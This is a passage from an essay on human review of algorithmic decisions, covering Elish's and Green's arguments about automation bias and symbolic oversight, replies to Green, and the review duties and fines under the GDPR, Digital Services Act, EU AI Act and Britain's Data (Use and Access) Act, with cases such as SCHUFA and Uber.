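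To decide who is answerable for a mistake, safety investigators sometimes ask whether another competent person would probably have made it with the same information, time and rules. This is called a substitution test. If the answer is yes, the people who set those conditions are the most responsible. Any civil servant who received a Dutch file without the reason for its score would have had the same difficulty. But a detective who doesn't check where a suspect was at the time of a theft has skipped a step that many colleagues would have taken.

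Elish also gives a counterexample. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s, and the press blamed the computer. By the time the public reports appeared, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. This suggests that organisations should be slower to announce "human error" in the first days after a mistake. However, Elish writes about public perceptions, not legal liability, and a few famous accidents can't show how often operators take undeserved blame.

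### Green's case against oversight rules

Elish is concerned with what happens to the reviewer after a mistake. Green argues that rules requiring human reviewers make such mistakes more likely, because they help faulty systems get adopted.

Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Of these, 20 restrict decisions that an algorithm makes alone, 14 emphasize that staff keep their discretion, and 7 require "meaningful" human involvement. None of those 7 defines "meaningful" precisely, but they suggest that reviewers must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand it and weigh all the relevant information.

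Green first objects that people mostly can't do what these policies ask. They often accept a program's bad advice and reject its good advice, and automation bias persists even after training. Police in London judged face matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white ones with the same risk score. Explaining the program's answer can increase people's trust in wrong answers.

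The second objection is that if reviewers don't catch the errors, a rule requiring review reassures the public without protecting anyone. It also lets an agency praise its program as more accurate than people while assuring critics that people will correct it. Austria's employment service described its algorithm as objective and precise, but when challenged called it only a second opinion.

In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges could consider a risk score at sentencing as long as it did not determine the sentence. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score is useless unless it changes some sentences, in which case it has to be good enough for that purpose.

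Green would therefore require agencies to justify an algorithm before they use it. The proposal would ban some uses, such as police face recognition. For the rest, the agency would consider how trustworthy the program is and how much discretion the decision needs to account for individual circumstances. It could not use an untrustworthy program for decisions that need a lot of discretion, but it could let a trustworthy one decide routine cases largely on its own.

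If the agency wanted people and the program to work together, it would have to test them together, first with ordinary volunteers and then with the staff who would use the program. It would publish the results, and then an elected body, or the public through a consultation, would have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires its city council to approve surveillance technology. After approval, the agency would keep monitoring how staff used the program.

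A supermarket could apply the testing stage to face recognition. Before installing cameras, it would show staff right and wrong alerts on the actual handheld device and count how many wrong ones they accepted. This would cost little compared with a trial on real shoppers, and it might have revealed that staff struggle to find the right customer from an extreme close-up of a face.

### Replies to Green

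One reply is that reviewers sometimes catch serious errors. Green acknowledges a study in which child welfare screeners in Allegheny County overrode many faulty scores, but weighs it against other evidence that algorithms mislead experts. That evidence applies best to reviewers who see only what the program saw. The screeners had more information than the program, and a rule could require that other reviewers have more too.

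The Allegheny case also shows a limit of testing in advance. An unanticipated fault caused the wrong scores, so an earlier experiment would probably not have included it. Reviewers are useful partly because they can catch such faults, and a test that contains only expected errors will undervalue them.

Green's proposal also holds algorithms to a standard that human decisions don't have to meet. If an agency can't prove that its staff and algorithm work well together, the default in many cases is to let people decide alone. But guards who recognise offenders from memory also accuse the wrong shoppers, and shops don't have to prove how often this happens. A fair test would compare the new system with whatever it replaces.

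Political approval may be the weakest part of the plan. The 2024 Dutch inquiry found that members of parliament had pushed for harsh fraud policy and passed bad laws, so parliament might well have approved the risk model in 2013. Publication could still have helped, because somebody might have objected years earlier to the question about Dutch citizenship.

The most important reply is that people may be owed an individual judgment, as Binns argues. If they are, a parent who loses her childcare benefit is owed an explanation from someone who can restore it, even if that person is no more accurate than the program.

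But this reply justifies only some human checks. The parent is owed an official who hears her appeal, explains the decision and can reverse it. A civil servant who approves a flag without knowing the reason for it gives her none of this. An agency short of money should therefore hire a few reviewers with time and authority before it hires many to click "confirm". Reviewing appeals would not be enough for an arrest, where the harm occurs before anyone can appeal.

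### Who must review, and what a breach costs

European and British law combines these ideas imperfectly. The table shows the main rules as they stand in December 2026.

| Rule | Who must review | When | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 22 | A person who can change the decision | When someone contests a permitted automated decision | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
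| EU Digital Services Act, Article 20 | Qualified staff, who may supervise automated tools | When a user complains about a platform's decision | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Trained people with authority; two of them for many biometric matches | While the system is in use, and before anyone acts on such a match; from December 2027 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
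| UK data protection law, Articles 22A to 22D | A person who is meaningfully involved | When someone contests a significant automated decision | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |

Where there are two figures, the higher one applies, except that small companies pay the lower one under the AI Act. These fines fall on organisations, not individual reviewers. This partly addresses Elish's concern, though an employer can still discipline the reviewer.

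### Article 22 and symbolic reviewers

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person state their case, contest the decision and have a human intervene. People harmed by a breach of the GDPR can claim compensation.

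European guidance is meant to stop organisations from using the word "solely" to avoid the rule by having an employee approve everything. It requires oversight that is more than a "token gesture", from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The courts have since applied much the same principle.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case involving SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman who was refused a loan wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated her score. The agency argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise the applicant would face a lender that could not explain the score and an agency that denied having decided anything.

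The ruling matters beyond credit. If an employer nearly always rejects applicants whom a vendor's program scores badly, the vendor may legally be the one making the decision, even though a recruiter signs the rejection letter. How heavily someone must rely on a score for this to apply is still open to argument. An operator would need to show how often its staff depart from the score and why.

Another ruling, from February 2025, strengthened the right to an explanation. An automated credit check had prevented an Austrian woman from getting a mobile phone contract costing about €10 a month. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the check had used her data to reach the result, and that a complicated formula would not be enough.

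Uber closed several drivers' accounts over alleged fraud and said that its staff had examined the cases. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown the staff's involvement to be much more than symbolic. It treated the closures as automated decisions and ordered Uber to explain them. That October, a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to comply fully. The appeal court had reached a similar conclusion about the fraud scores that Ola, a rival ride-hailing firm, gave its drivers.

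These rulings rightly put the burden of proof on the company. It can keep a record of what its employee in another country looked at, which a driver cannot know. The Dutch authorities would have trouble meeting the same burden, because they suspended benefit payments before a civil servant had read the file.

### Complaints to online platforms

The Digital Services Act lets a platform make its first decision automatically. If the platform removes a post or closes an account for breaking the law or the platform's rules, the user has at least six months to complain, free of charge. The platform may not decide the complaint by automated means alone, and qualified staff must supervise the decision. The same applies when a user complains that the platform left up something she had reported. Most small companies are exempt.

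"Supervise" is a weak enough word that a platform might argue it had complied if one employee oversaw a program that rejects thousands of complaints a day. The rule also covers only services that spread users' content to the public, so someone banned from a private chatbot may have to rely on the GDPR instead.

In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta was breaking the Digital Services Act because its appeals process did not appear to let users explain themselves or submit evidence, such as a doctor's request for a photograph.

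### The postponed rules of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to describing a competent reviewer. It covers "high-risk" systems, including many of those used for recruitment, public benefits, policing and biometric identification. Makers must design these systems so that people can understand the systems' limits, remain aware of automation bias, override a result and stop the system. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

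The Act is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance by comparing them with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Separate checks keep the first reviewer's answer from influencing the second, but the same lookalike can still fool both, and the Act does not require either to find other evidence.

EU or national law can waive the two-person rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where mistakes can be most harmful, if lawmakers consider the rule disproportionate. The police might then need only one reviewer before an arrest, while a shop would need two before asking someone to leave.

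None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an EU regulation that came into force on 27 July postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those for biometrics and employment, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

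The same law weakened a duty to train staff. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that organisations no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI, but only have to support their learning. Several countries have also not yet appointed the authorities that will supervise certain systems. Until the end of 2027, someone in the EU whom a camera misidentifies will have to rely mainly on data protection law.

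### Britain's looser rules

British law, by contrast, has become more permissive since the country left the EU. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22's general ban and narrow exceptions with broad permission for automated decisions, subject to safeguards. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026, and Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that they are not retroactive.

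In Britain, an organisation may now make most significant decisions automatically. It must tell the person about the decision, let her respond and contest it, and provide human intervention if she asks. This makes review on appeal more important. The law firm Littler expects the change to make automated decisions significantly easier for employers in Britain than in the EU.

Stricter limits remain for sensitive information, such as health data and biometric data used to identify someone. A British shop that let a face match alone decide whom to exclude would probably still need explicit consent or a strong legal justification if the exclusion counted as a significant decision. The *Automated individual decision-making* (2018) provisions of the Data Protection Act set parallel rules for the police, and those rules also came fully into force in February.

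The new law is clearer than the GDPR about what makes a decision solely automated. A decision is solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved, so a reviewer who only rubber-stamps it does not count. But the law leaves open what "meaningful" means and lets a minister specify what qualifies. If a reviewer never learns why the system picked a case, as in the Netherlands, a minister could specify that the review qualifies or that it does not. The data protection regulator began consulting on guidance in March 2026.
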